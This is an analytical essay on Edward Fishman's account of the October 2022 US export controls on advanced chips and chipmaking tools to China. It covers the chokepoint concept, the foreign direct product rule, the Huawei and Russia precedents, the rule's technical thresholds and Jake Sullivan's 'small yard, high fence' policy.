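# Edward Fishman on the October 2022 chip export controls against China

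## Fishman, his book and the idea of a chokepoint

Export controls are rules that bar companies from sending certain goods abroad without a government licence. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces many US export controls, restricted exports to China of advanced chips, supercomputer parts and the tools for making chips. These controls applied to the whole country, whereas the first Trump administration's chip controls had targeted individual Chinese companies. Edward Fishman, a former US sanctions official, recounts how Washington arrived at the 2022 controls in *Chokepoints* (2025), his history of American economic warfare. His explanation relies on the idea of a chokepoint, a part of the world economy that one country or a few allies dominate and can close to a rival with little harm to themselves, and that others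 cannot quickly replace.

### The author and the book

Fishman worked in the US government between 2011 and 2017. The Council on Foreign Relations' biography, *Edward Fishman*, lists posts at the Treasury, the Pentagon and the State Department. At State he first worked on Iran sanctions. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, he led the sanctions office's work on Russia and Europe, helping to design the sanctions on Russia and negotiate them with allies. He also advised Secretary of State John Kerry as a member of the Policy Planning Staff. He later worked at technology companies before moving to Columbia University, and in 2026 he became director of the Council's center for geoeconomics, the study of how states use economic means for political ends.

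None of those government posts dealt with chips, and he had been out of office for five years when BIS issued the October 2022 controls, so he writes about them as a historian. For the chapters on the first Trump administration's campaign against Chinese technology firms, he interviewed people who ran it, including Matt Pottinger, then deputy national security adviser, and Nazak Nikakhtar, then a senior Commerce official. For the chapter on the October 2022 controls, his notes to *Chokepoints* cite no interviews of his own, only speeches, official documents, books and press reports. Alex Zerden (2025), a former Treasury official, finds in *A Primer on 21st-Century Economic Weapons* that the book is at its best on the 2014 Russia sanctions, which Fishman saw from the inside. The chip chapter may be just as accurate, but it adds less to the public record.

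The book has 68 short chapters in six parts. Part One goes from ancient Athens to the rise of the dollar and explains how the chokepoints came into being. Part Two covers the financial campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, and Part Three the sanctions on Russia after it annexed Crimea. Part Four covers China's technological rise and the American measures against the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei, and Part Five the response to Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The October 2022 controls come in chapter 65, "Small Yard and High Fence", which opens Part Six, "The World Economic Rupture". By placing them after Ukraine rather than with the rest of the China story in Part Four, Fishman presents them as the product of the campaigns against Huawei and Russia, and as the start of a general breakdown in economic trust. That breakdown leads to his conclusion that economic interdependence,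 economic security and geopolitical competition form an "impossible trinity" and cannot all last together.

Chapter 65 is only seven or eight pages long, while Part Four has twelve chapters on China. Much of the reasoning behind the controls is therefore elsewhere in the book or in Fishman's later writing.

### What counts as a chokepoint

Fishman takes his definition of economic warfare from a 1958 textbook by Thomas Schelling, the economist and theorist of nuclear strategy. Schelling defined it as damaging another country by economic means, or threatening to, in order to put pressure on it. In practice the means are mostly sanctions, export controls and tariffs, as The Strategist's *Bookshelf* (2025) explains in a review of the book. Fishman prefers Schelling's term to "economic statecraft", which the political scientist David Baldwin coined, because Baldwin's term also covers rewards and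 Fishman is writing about economic weapons.

The word "chokepoint" comes from geography. Fishman opens the book at the Bosphorus, the strait that ships must pass through to leave the Black Sea. The step from straits to economic systems owes much to the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, whom Fishman credits in the notes to his introduction. In "Weaponized Interdependence" (2019), they argued that global finance and data run through a few hubs, and that a state with authority over a hub can watch the traffic, which they called the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they called the chokepoint effect. Their leading case was SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange cross-border payments. SWIFT cut off sanctioned Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

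Fishman applies the idea to markets as well as networks, and he has since turned it into a test. Fishman (2026), in *How to Fight an Economic War*, an essay in the journal Foreign Affairs, gives three marks of a true chokepoint:

- **Concentration.** One country, or a coalition of close allies, holds a dominant share of the market.
- **No quick substitute.** The target cannot find a replacement in the short term.
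- **Asymmetric harm.** Closing the market hurts the target badly and the country that closes it very little.

Fishman sets the bar for concentration at close to 90 percent. The dollar is involved in nearly 90 percent of foreign exchange transactions, China refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths (metals used in magnets, motors and missiles), and Nvidia has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips. The United States is the world's largest importer, but it takes only about 13 percent of world imports, so a country shut out of the American market can still sell almost everywhere else. Fishman thinks this helps explain why President Trump's tariffs have so often failed to coerce other countries.

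A large market share does not create a chokepoint if other producers can catch up quickly. In January 2020 the United States bought about three-quarters of its imported medical masks from China, and when Beijing curbed exports, American shelves emptied. Within a year of the outbreak, American factories had quadrupled their output of N95 masks. Rare earths are harder to replace quickly because a new mine typically takes nine years to reach production.

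His clearest case of asymmetric harm is again Chinese. China earned about $3.4 billion from exports of rare earths and magnets in 2024, while researchers at the US Geological Survey estimated that losing 30 percent of its supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would cost the American economy more than $600 billion. Canada is the opposite case, because heavy tariffs would injure both countries. It sends more than 75 percent of its exports to the United States and could not easily redirect them, but American refineries, power grids and car plants depend on Canadian supplies.

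The test is useful but less precise than its figures suggest. The 90 percent threshold is a rule of thumb drawn from a handful of cases, and Fishman does not say how long the "short term" lasts. For hospitals without masks, a few months was too long. The question is harder for chips because a ban that holds for three years and fails in the tenth could count as a success or a failure, depending on what it was meant to achieve. Other countries can also use chokepoints against the United States. In *The Weaponized World Economy*, published in Foreign Affairs, Farrell and Newman write that the United States is now learning how it feels to be the target.

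### The chip supply chain

An AI chip is a processor, such as Nvidia's A100, built to do the many parallel calculations needed to train and run AI models. No country makes one from start to finish. Nvidia designs its chips in California with American software, and a Taiwanese company manufactures them on American, Dutch and Japanese machines. Whether chips are a chokepoint, and which country controls it, therefore depends on the stage of production.

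| Stage | Leading companies | Who can close it to China |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia (US) | The United States alone |
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens EDA (German-owned, US-based) | The United States alone |
| Tools that deposit, etch and inspect layers | Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | The United States for a time; with Japan, for longer |
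| Lithography, the printing of chip patterns with light | ASML (Netherlands), Nikon and Canon (Japan) | The Netherlands and Japan, under US pressure |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | Taiwan and South Korea, or the United States through their need for its tools |

In chip design, Nvidia's market share comes close to Fishman's threshold for a chokepoint. But China has able chip designers, including Huawei's, and a ban on finished Nvidia chips gives them a captive market. These designers still need software to lay out and check billions of transistors, and the main suppliers of that software do much of their work in the United States. Copies already installed in China can keep running for a while, so a ban on software takes effect more slowly than a ban on machines. Above all, the designers need a factory to make their chips.

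Lithography is the stage with the fewest substitutes. Only ASML sells machines for EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns. Each machine is the size of a bus and costs about $150 million, and customers need long training from ASML's staff to run it. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had ordered one, but the Dutch government, under American pressure, withheld the export licence years before October 2022. ASML could still sell China its older machines, which print coarser patterns but make serviceable chips. To limit those sales, the United States had to ask for Dutch help again.

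American toolmakers give Washington more room to act alone. In October 2018 the Commerce Department put Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed maker of memory chips, on the Entity List, a register of foreign companies to which American firms may not sell without a licence. Fishman notes that the company was months from full-scale production; by the following January it had stopped. A new factory could not make chips without American tools at first, but over several years Japanese and other suppliers could take the orders that American firms had to refuse.

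Asymmetric harm is most in doubt here, because China was the world's biggest buyer of chipmaking equipment in 2021, when worldwide sales reached a record $102.6 billion. Toolmakers that stop selling there give up their largest market, and if only the Americans stop, they lose the revenue while China keeps its supply. Washington needed the Dutch and the Japanese to join both to make the controls work and to limit the harm to its own companies.

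Fabrication poses a different difficulty. Production is concentrated, with Taiwan making about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, as Fishman says in chapter 65, but the factories are outside the United States and belong to foreign companies. The United States relies on a legal device to control what they sell.

### The foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad with American technology, software or tools.

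Suppose Huawei designs a phone processor in China and sends the design to TSMC. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, on production lines that include machines from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, and ships it to Huawei. No American company has sold Huawei anything, and the chip has never entered the United States. Huawei had been on the Entity List since May 2019, but the listing covered only American goods and foreign goods with more than a set share of American content, so it did not apply to TSMC's chips.

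On 15 May 2020 BIS changed the rule for Huawei so that chips made for it with American tools fell under US law, and TSMC needed a licence from BIS to deliver them. TSMC is Taiwanese and could in theory have refused to comply, but the US had leverage because TSMC could not keep an advanced factory running for long without American machines, spare parts and software. By June it had cut its ties with Huawei.

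The May version covered only chips that Huawei had designed, so Huawei could still buy ready-made ones from another company, such as MediaTek of Taiwan. In August 2020 BIS extended the rule to practically any chip made with American technology if Huawei was a party to the sale. MediaTek applied for permission to keep supplying Huawei, and Samsung reportedly prepared to stop. However it is drafted, the rule works only as long as foreign factories need American technology, and every use of it gives them and their Chinese customers a reason to look for alternatives.

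### Huawei and Russia

Huawei is the closest thing to an experiment in the book, because the United States tried to cut it off twice. The first attempt, which Fishman covers in a chapter called "A False Start", was adding Huawei to the Entity List in May 2019. Huawei then reported that its sales for the first half of the year had risen 23 percent. That figure slightly overstates how well the company withstood the listing, which covered only the last six weeks of the period. Still, Huawei had stockpiled about a year's worth of chips, and American suppliers soon found lawful ways to keep selling to it.

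The second attempt, which used the foreign direct product rule, went differently. It hurt Huawei badly, but the company survived and began to recover. Huawei's revenue reached 891.4 billion yuan in 2020 and then, in Fishman's account, fell by almost 30 percent. In 2023 it was 704.2 billion yuan, about a fifth below the 2020 level. Part of the drop came from the sale of Honor, Huawei's cheaper phone brand, in November 2020, though the chip shortage was a main reason for that sale. The cut-off was also far from complete. Between November 2020 and April 2021, the Commerce Department licensed suppliers to sell Huawei goods worth tens of billions of dollars.

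The rule also changed British policy on Huawei. In January 2020, despite repeated American appeals, Britain had decided to let the company supply a limited part of its 5G network. After the May rule, British officials could no longer be sure which chips Huawei would use or how well its equipment would work, and in July the government banned it from the network. Beijing held back from blacklisting American companies in return. "We had psyched ourselves out," Pottinger told Fishman. For officials who had feared a serious reprisal, Beijing's restraint was evidence that the harm was asymmetric, at least when the target was one company.

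BIS used the method on a larger scale against Russia. On 24 February 2022, the day of the invasion, it applied the foreign direct product rule to the entire country. Almost forty other governments imposed their own restrictions, and in return their companies were largely exempt from the American rule. Fishman writes in chapter 65 that the controls wrought havoc on Russia's arms industry. His source is the State Department, which had reason to judge its own policy favourably, and his notes also record that China was sending Russia microchips in early 2023. Many weapons run on ordinary chips, which are much easier to replace than advanced ones.

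Zerden also sees the measures against Huawei and ZTE as the forerunners of what the Biden administration did to Russia and China in 2022. The Huawei precedent applied to China more readily than the Russian one. The measures against Huawei showed that American tools gave Washington leverage over factories in Taiwan, whichever Chinese customer placed the order. A coalition had formed against Russia within days, but Russia was a small market for chips and few companies lost much by leaving it, while China was the toolmakers' biggest customer. Even so, by the end of April 2022, barely two months after the Russia rule, The Economist was reporting that America had a plan to throttle Chinese chipmakers.

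## How the October 2022 controls were made and how they worked

President Biden had approved that plan months before The Economist wrote about it. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, reports that work on the plan began during the presidential transition and that Biden approved it in early 2022. Fishman wrote this chapter from public sources, so the article is a useful check on it, as are two interviews with Alan Estevez, who ran BIS under Biden.

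### The officials and the plan

Fishman begins with officials who came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank that Georgetown University launched in 2019. Jason Matheny led it, and Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan helped write reports there urging the United States and its allies to restrict the flow of chips and chipmaking tools to China. By 2021 all four had joined the Biden administration. The Wire China adds a second group, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up. Its 750-page report in 2021 recommended export controls. The planners were already using the idea of chokepoints, which became central to Fishman's book several years later. Chris McGuire, who led the commission's research before joining the administration, recalled realising that "we had a chokepoint in the semiconductor supply chain" and that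 the Trump administration had shown how to close it.

They also had almost two years to prepare the chip controls. On the Lawfare podcast in 2025, Fishman complained that in a crisis, American officials usually scramble to the Situation Room and pick sanctions with very little analysis. Estevez told The Wire China in 2026 that before any major control, his bureau worked through a checklist covering the purpose, the chances of success, enforcement, the effect on industry, the need for allies and the likely retaliation. Officials started with chipmaking tools and then extended that work to a ban on AI chips.

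The interviews complicate Fishman's decision to place the China controls after the Russian ones. Two people told The Wire China that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, asked at a Christmas party in 2021 why the United States would not use the foreign direct product rule on Russia if it was planning to use it on China. If they remember correctly, officials designed the measure with China in mind but applied it to Russia first. The evidence linking the China controls to Trump's earlier controls on Huawei is firmer. Fishman told the Center on Global Energy Policy that the Huawei controls had set off a much broader technology contest, and Estevez likewise describes a continuous policy from Trump's first term to Biden's.

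The Biden administration kept pressing the Dutch to withhold the licence for SMIC's EUV machine. Fishman cites a warning from 2021 that export controls could backfire. Restricting other chipmaking machines from the Netherlands and Japan was harder. Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Kevin Wolf, a former export control official, write in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (2022) that American officials had been raising the matter with both governments since Biden's inauguration. EUV machines had been under international controls for years, but these other tools had not, and most of the chips they made went into commercial products. The Dutch thought the military threat was too indirect to justify controls of their own. Japan was more sympathetic but had no reason to act without the Dutch.

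Two things made officials unwilling to wait. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, the much faster successor to the A100, and officials wanted controls in place before Chinese companies could buy it. Then Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan on 2 August 2022, and China fired missiles into the waters around the island. Fishman describes the drills as a rehearsal for an amphibious assault. He writes that merchant ships cleared the area and that Beijing banned imports from more than a hundred Taiwanese brands, then turns to the order that stopped Nvidia's sales.

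A former official told The Wire China that the order was not Washington's response to the drills, although the drills created an "enabling environment" and made the work more urgent. Biden had signed off on the controls months earlier, so the visit can explain the timing at most.

Later that August, officials privately told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the A100 and H100 to China. AMD, its main American rival, received a similar letter. The news became public on 1 September and drew the objection that a ban would hand Nvidia's Chinese customers to Chinese designers, who needed the sales to improve their chips. By one estimate, Nvidia had 95 percent of AI chip sales in China. In *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) accepts this reasoning but thinks it applies only to a policy that stopped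 at restricting chip sales. On 7 October BIS also restricted the factories, tools and components that Chinese designers would need to take Nvidia's place.

### Why AI and supercomputers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the rule, justifies the controls by citing three uses of advanced computing in China. Engineers use supercomputers to design and test weapons, including nuclear warheads and hypersonic missiles. The armed forces use AI to speed up planning and logistics and to run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence. The state also uses AI to monitor its citizens. The evidence is most specific for the weapons work. In 2015 BIS put four Chinese supercomputing organisations on the Entity List over suspected nuclear work, among them the National University of Defense Technology, which built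 its Tianhe-2 supercomputer with American processors.

Estevez, a former Pentagon weapons buyer, put most weight on the second. He compared access to the best chips to having better radar, and said the United States never wants to send its forces into a fair fight.

Chips are also easier to control than other inputs to AI, such as methods, which researchers publish, and engineers, who can change employers. AI chips are physical objects made in very few factories, and their makers advertise how many calculations each chip performs per second. BIS could therefore set a performance limit and require a licence to export any chip above it.

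The controls covered the whole country because narrower ones had failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its Xeon processors to the National University of Defense Technology. According to CSIS, the university got them through shell companies and kept building supercomputers with them. China's policy of "military-civil fusion" is meant to give the armed forces access to commercial technology, so American officials concluded that they could not supply Chinese companies without also supplying the military.

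That reasoning has a drawback, because nearly everything the rule restricted was an ordinary commercial product. As Rasser and Wolf point out, the United States had already prohibited exports to China of chips designed for weapons for decades. At a CNAS event three weeks after the announcement, Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment asked Estevez whether the damage to China's economy might exceed the damage to its military. Estevez did not dispute that it might. He replied, in CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), that national security would override such a concern and that the rule affected only the top end of the industry.

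Chinese companies could also get around a limit on chips by renting computing power in foreign data centres, which the rule generally allowed, and researchers might find methods that needed less computing power. Rasser and Wolf cited the possibility of such methods as a reason to act at once. Others wanted to save the chip ban for later, when AI would need even more computing power and losing the chips would hurt more. Rasser and Wolf doubted that anyone could forecast when that would be.

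### What the rule covered

The rule has five main parts, which came into force on three dates in October 2022.

| Part | What needed a licence | Threshold | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Chips for China, and computers containing them | Data transfer of 600 gigabytes per second and a processing score of 4,800 | 21 October |
| Supercomputers | Chips and parts that the seller knows are for a supercomputer in China | 100 petaflops at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet | 21 October |
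| Chipmaking | Certain machines, and any item under US jurisdiction for a factory making advanced chips | Logic at 16/14 nanometres or below; DRAM at 18 or below; NAND with 128 layers or more | 7 October |
| US persons | Shipping goods to those factories, or servicing equipment there | Same as for chipmaking | 12 October |
| Foreign-made goods | Chips and supercomputer parts made abroad with US technology; a wider range for 28 listed Chinese organisations | Same as for chips and supercomputers | 21 October |

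For most applications BIS announced a "presumption of denial", which made the licence requirement close to a ban.

A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. The supercomputer provision depends on how the buyer will use a product, so even a processor far below the chip thresholds needs a licence if the seller knows it will go into such a machine. The maximum volume of about 1,180 cubic metres limits the definition to dense systems that would fit in a small hall.

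The chipmaking limits cover three kinds of chip. Logic chips do the calculating, DRAM holds the data a computer is working on, and NAND keeps data when the power is off. A smaller nanometre figure means a finer, more advanced chip, while NAND makers add capacity by stacking more layers. The rule also covers any factory that makes logic chips with "non-planar" transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon. Chipmakers need these transistors for the finest designs.

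These limits apply to factories as well as machines. Once a Chinese factory makes chips beyond the thresholds, an American company needs a licence to sell it even an old machine or a spare part. The logic limit covered one of SMIC's existing production lines. According to CSIS, SMIC had only just reached mass production at 14 nanometres, eight years after Intel, and losing American equipment and service threatened to close the line. YMTC, China's leading maker of NAND, was in a similar position when Apple was considering it as a supplier for iPhones.

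Chinese companies could still make chips at 28 nanometres and above, which Estevez said were good enough for washing machines and airbags. BIS also promised to consider licence applications case by case for factories in China owned by American or allied companies. But it required licences for parts that Chinese firms would use to build their own chipmaking machines, so that they could not simply copy the tools they had lost access to.

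Analysts disagreed about how severe the controls were. Sheehan (2022), in *Biden's Unprecedented Semiconductor Bet*, described rules that aimed to "fatally undermine" China's ability to make chips. Emily Kilcrease told The Wire China in November 2022 that the rule was not meant to knock out the whole industry (Northrop, 2022, *Stuck in the Middle with ASML*). Part of the difference is scope, since the rule could be fatal to SMIC's best production line, but most Chinese chips came from older lines.

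The ban on help from US persons, meaning American citizens, residents and companies, surprised the industry most. US law already let BIS stop Americans from supporting foreign programmes for weapons of mass destruction. BIS extended that power to advanced chip factories in China, arguing that their chips could end up in such weapons and that outsiders could not tell which ones would. The ban applies even to equipment that US export law does not otherwise cover, so an American engineer could no longer repair a Japanese machine at SMIC's advanced factory without a licence, although a Japanese engineer working for a Japanese company could. Estevez said he wanted to reach the people making decisions and working on the production lines, not "the billing clerk". Rasser and Wolf called this part of the rule a "quiet masterstroke" because chipmaking machines break down often and the ban affected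 lines that were already running.

For foreign-made goods, BIS extended the method it had used on Huawei to all of China, so factories abroad needed a licence to supply any Chinese customer with a chip above the thresholds. The 28 organisations that faced wider restrictions were already on the Entity List and included supercomputing centres, universities with military ties, and the facial recognition software makers SenseTime and Megvii.

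### The A100, the A800 and the smuggler

A chip needs a licence only if it meets two thresholds. The first is the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips, not counting transfers to and from ordinary working memory. The second is a processing score, which BIS calculates by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Including the bits stops a company from lowering a chip's score by quoting its speed at a different precision.

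According to Nvidia's specifications, the A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Its score is 16 × 312, or 4,992, just over the limit of 4,800. The score is the same with 8-bit numbers, because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. Its links to other Nvidia chips carry 600 gigabytes per second, exactly the other limit. The A100 needed a licence because it reached both limits.

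Nvidia then made the A800 for Chinese customers. It also scores 4,992, but its links carry only 400 gigabytes per second. The ordinary connection to the rest of the computer adds about 64, for a total of about 464. That put the A800 below one of the two thresholds, so Nvidia could sell it to most Chinese buyers without a licence.

BIS required both because a rule based on processing power alone might also have covered chips in video game consoles. Fast links distinguish chips built for data centres. A large AI model is too big for one chip, so engineers divide the training among hundreds or thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging results. Slower links delay these exchanges but do not reduce the calculations each chip can do, and engineers can arrange the work so that the chips exchange less. For a year, Chinese companies could buy a chip with all of the A100's processing power and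 two-thirds of its link speed, until BIS changed the thresholds in October 2023 to cover it.

The same arithmetic can test the story that opens Fishman's chapter. Mellor (2022) reported in *China's chip shortage is so bad a woman was just caught smuggling* that on 25 November 2022 Chinese customs officers stopped a woman travelling from Macau to Zhuhai with 202 processors and nine phones under a false pregnancy bump. Fishman then describes Chinese firms stockpiling foreign chips, followed by the October controls, so the woman appears to be smuggling what Washington had banned.

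The smuggler's processors almost certainly fell below the performance thresholds in the October 2022 controls. PC Gamer's *'Pregnant' smuggler caught after 200 CPUs are found in her prosthetic belly* identifies them as Intel's Alder Lake, a family made for ordinary personal computers. The reports do not give the models, but even the fastest exchanges less than 200 gigabytes per second with the rest of the computer, and its processing score is a small fraction of the rule's threshold of 4,800. An exporter would have needed a licence under the new rule only for a forbidden use or customer, such as a supercomputer. One estimate valued the load at $37,000 to $164,000, or roughly $180 to $810 a processor.

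There are simpler explanations for the smuggling. Mellor traces China's chip shortage to the pandemic in 2020, though she adds that the October controls made it worse. Macau is also a separate customs territory, so the woman may have been avoiding Chinese import taxes, which would explain why Chinese officers arrested her. Earlier that year, they had caught a man with 160 processors strapped to his body. The story shows that people in China would go to some trouble for foreign chips, but it is poor evidence of what the October controls did.

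### The first effects and the allies

The controls disrupted Chinese chipmakers within days. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA halted dealings with customers in China, and by 10 October Chinese chip stocks had lost $8.6 billion in value, according to the Financial Times. Fishman rounds this up to almost $10 billion. The stock losses reflected investors' fears, but the companies' withdrawal is better evidence of harm because Chinese factories relied on the toolmakers' engineers to keep machines running. When a reporter at the event with CNAS asked Estevez how many Americans had left their jobs in China, he had no figure.

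BIS tried to limit the damage to other countries' supply chains. Until April 2023 it let companies from outside China, with some exceptions, keep using Chinese plants to assemble and test restricted chips for customers elsewhere.

The United States had acted without its allies, and Estevez called the rule a "down payment" to show them that American companies would bear losses too. The risk of acting alone was limited at first, because only American companies then made the roughly eleven kinds of machine that BIS had restricted. Estevez expected an agreement with the allies before foreign competitors could develop their own versions. Rasser and Wolf thought he had little time, because Tokyo Electron and the Dutch company ASM International could produce substitutes within months.

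The American rule caused some Dutch losses before the Netherlands imposed any controls of its own. ASM International, a separate company from ASML, expected the rule to cut its sales in China by 40 percent. China provided about 16 percent of its revenue, so it would lose around 6 percent of the total. Northrop reported that ASML could still do substantial business in China with its older machines.

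Talks sped up after the rule came out. In January 2023 Sullivan received his Dutch and Japanese counterparts separately at Blair House, the guest house near the White House, and gave them a picture of three arrows stitched together, from a Japanese parable about strength in numbers. Both governments agreed by the end of the month to follow the American lead and announced export restrictions in March. Chinese chipmakers bought machines in the meantime. In February, Chinese firms were already stockpiling equipment ahead of the new restrictions, according to a press report that Fishman cites.

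Accounts still differ on how closely the three countries' rules matched. Estevez told The Wire China that the negotiations had brought them "close to parity" and that the allies had agreed to stop major repairs, which he considered more important than routine servicing. Officials and analysts in The Wire China's earlier article said that the American rules were stricter on the choice of companies, on tools and on servicing, and that the allies went along reluctantly. Under Fishman's test, a coalition of close allies can hold a chokepoint together, but this coalition depended on more than a shared fear of China. Kazuto Suzuki, a professor at the University of Tokyo, said that Japan's main motive was to keep China from developing AI for military use, but also that his government could accept the lost sales and not a conflict with the United States.

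## The "small yard, high fence" and the aim of holding China back

Jake Sullivan gave the fullest public account of what the United States wanted from the controls. In chapter 65, Fishman relies on two of Sullivan's speeches, which are hard to reconcile. In September 2022, Sullivan said the country needed the largest possible lead in certain technologies. In April 2023, he said it would restrict only a narrow range of technologies and keep trading with China in the rest.

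### The two speeches

Sullivan gave the first speech on 16 September 2022, three weeks before BIS issued the rule. The host was the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a policy group founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that American export controls had long followed a "sliding scale", on which the United States needed to stay "only a couple of generations ahead" of its rivals. He considered that approach out of date and said the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips.

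He also named three families of technology that he expected to matter most over the next decade: computing (in which he included microelectronics, quantum systems and AI), biotechnology, and clean energy. He called them "force multipliers" and said that leadership in each was a national security imperative. But he discussed them mainly as fields for investment, pointing to that summer's CHIPS and Science Act, which provided $52 billion for American chipmaking and research. When he turned to export controls, his only examples of technologies were chips.

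In one passage, Sullivan went beyond the aim of keeping a lead. He said the controls on Russia had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in military equipment, and had shown that such measures could "impose costs on adversaries" and weaken their forces over time. He did not say that he would do the same to China, but Martin Chorzempa, an economist at the Peterson Institute, concluded after the October rule that this was the intention. In ChinaTalk's *US-China Chip War with the Chip Avengers*, Chorzempa described the rule as an attempt to "roll back and degrade" what China could already do. The threat to SMIC's existing 14-nanometre line supports his reading.

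Sullivan gave the second speech, which was mostly about American industry and trade, at the Brookings Institution on 27 April 2023. Near the end of *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership* (Sullivan 2023), he said the administration was protecting foundational technologies "with a small yard and high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies and open trade in others. Borrowing from Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, he said he was for "de-risking and diversifying, not decoupling". De-risking means reducing dependence on a rival for sensitive goods, while decoupling means cutting economic ties across the board. He promised to limit the controls to technology that "could tilt the military balance".

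Fishman conflates the two speeches. On the page where he quotes Sullivan's "small yard" phrase, he also refers to the three families of technology, which Sullivan had named seven months before the "small yard" speech and for another purpose. A yard that held all of computing, biotechnology and clean energy would not be small. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, makes the same connection in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, which argues that the definition of national security grew until it included the supply chains for medicines, wind turbines and electric cars. Neither speech goes that far, since Sullivan did not propose export controls on wind turbines in either.

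### The origin of the phrase

The image predates the Biden administration, and the people who first used it wanted fewer controls. Robert Gates, President Obama's defense secretary, called for a system with "higher walls" around "fewer, more critical items". In *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security*, Gates (2010) recalled that at the CIA in 1982 he had wasted resources tracking technologies "you could buy at Radio Shack", a chain of electronics shops. The government was still reviewing tens of thousands of applications to export to European Union and NATO countries, and approving well over 95 percent of them. He wanted to move goods to a lower level of control as they became less sensitive. Arms Control Today's *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul* gives the reform's slogan as "higher fences around fewer items".

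Lorand Laskai and Samm Sacks took up the idea in Foreign Affairs in 2018. In May 2019, Sacks, then at the think tank New America, recommended a "small yard, high fence" policy to a House committee and credited the phrase to Gates. She offered three tests for what belonged in the yard. The technology had to be essential to military systems, not just useful to them. Knowledge of how to make it had to be rare outside the United States and like-minded countries. And the United States had to have a real lead, with no supplier in a country that lacked similar controls.

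Sullivan had adopted the phrase by 12 October 2022, five days after BIS issued the rule. In a speech at Georgetown University, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on the Biden-Harris Administration's National Security Strategy* (2022), he said that think tanks and universities had cited the concept for years, and added: "We are now implementing it." He said chokepoints for foundational technologies had to be inside the yard. Sullivan put forward the small yard and the aim of holding China back within a month of each other. Fishman cites the Georgetown speech elsewhere in the book for a remark about the G7, but he takes the phrase from the later Brookings speech, so a reader of chapter 65 could mistake the small yard for a later softening of the policy.

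He kept Gates's image of a small yard and high fence but dropped Gates's plan to loosen controls on a product as it aged. A sliding scale loosens controls in the same way, but a government that wants the largest possible lead has to keep the limit fixed.

### What a frozen limit does

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the best chip's performance doubles every two years and that China is at first allowed to buy chips a quarter as fast, which puts it two generations behind. A sliding-scale limit would also double every two years, while a frozen limit would stay at its starting value.

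| Year | Best chip | Sliding scale: best chip China may buy | Gap | Frozen limit: best chip China may buy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 25 | 4 times | 25 | 4 times |
| 2 | 200 | 50 | 4 times | 25 | 8 times |
| 4 | 400 | 100 | 4 times | 25 | 16 times |
| 6 | 800 | 200 | 4 times | 25 | 32 times |
| 8 | 1,600 | 400 | 4 times | 25 | 64 times |

Under the sliding scale, the world's best chip is always 4 times as fast as the best chip China may buy, which keeps China four years behind. If the limit is frozen instead, that ratio grows to 4 × 2^(t/2) after t years. By the eighth year, the best chip China may buy is as fast as the world's best was twelve years earlier.

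Under a sliding scale, Chinese buyers get chips twice as good every two years, as American buyers do, but later. The United States stays ahead by continuing to improve. Under a frozen limit, Chinese buyers get no improvement from abroad, and the gap grows by the progress they miss. A frozen limit therefore holds China back, even if the officials who set it speak only of keeping a lead.

The arithmetic covers only the chips that China imports legally. Chinese factories could learn to make better ones, which is why BIS restricted chipmaking tools too. Developers could also connect many slower chips. With a 16-fold gap, they would need at least sixteen chips to match one, and would have to pay for the extra hardware and electricity. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* lists this method among the things BIS underestimated in 2022. The real gap also started out smaller than the table shows, because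 the A800 that Nvidia could still sell to China was one generation behind the H100.

### Fishman's reading

In chapter 65 Fishman describes a contest for supremacy in frontier technologies. He supports this with a speech that Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, gave at Stanford ten days after the rule came out. Blinken put technology "at the heart" of the competition to shape the world after the post-Cold War period. Fishman quotes Sullivan's words about the largest lead just after describing the damage that the controls did to Russia, and again in the book's conclusion, just after recalling how the foreign direct product rule sent Huawei into steep decline. Both times, he presents the new aim after showing what export controls could do. That order matches Sullivan's own remarks about Russia, though officials had begun planning the China controls well before the invasion.

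The conclusion also contains the more hopeful idea that American dominance in AI chips could help secure the responsible use of AI. In a note, Fishman attributes this idea to Mustafa Suleyman, an AI entrepreneur and researcher, who argued in the Financial Times in September 2023 that the US government should use chips as a chokepoint to enforce global standards for safe and ethical AI. The government could, for example, attach conditions to an export licence and refuse the next generation of chips to a buyer who broke them.

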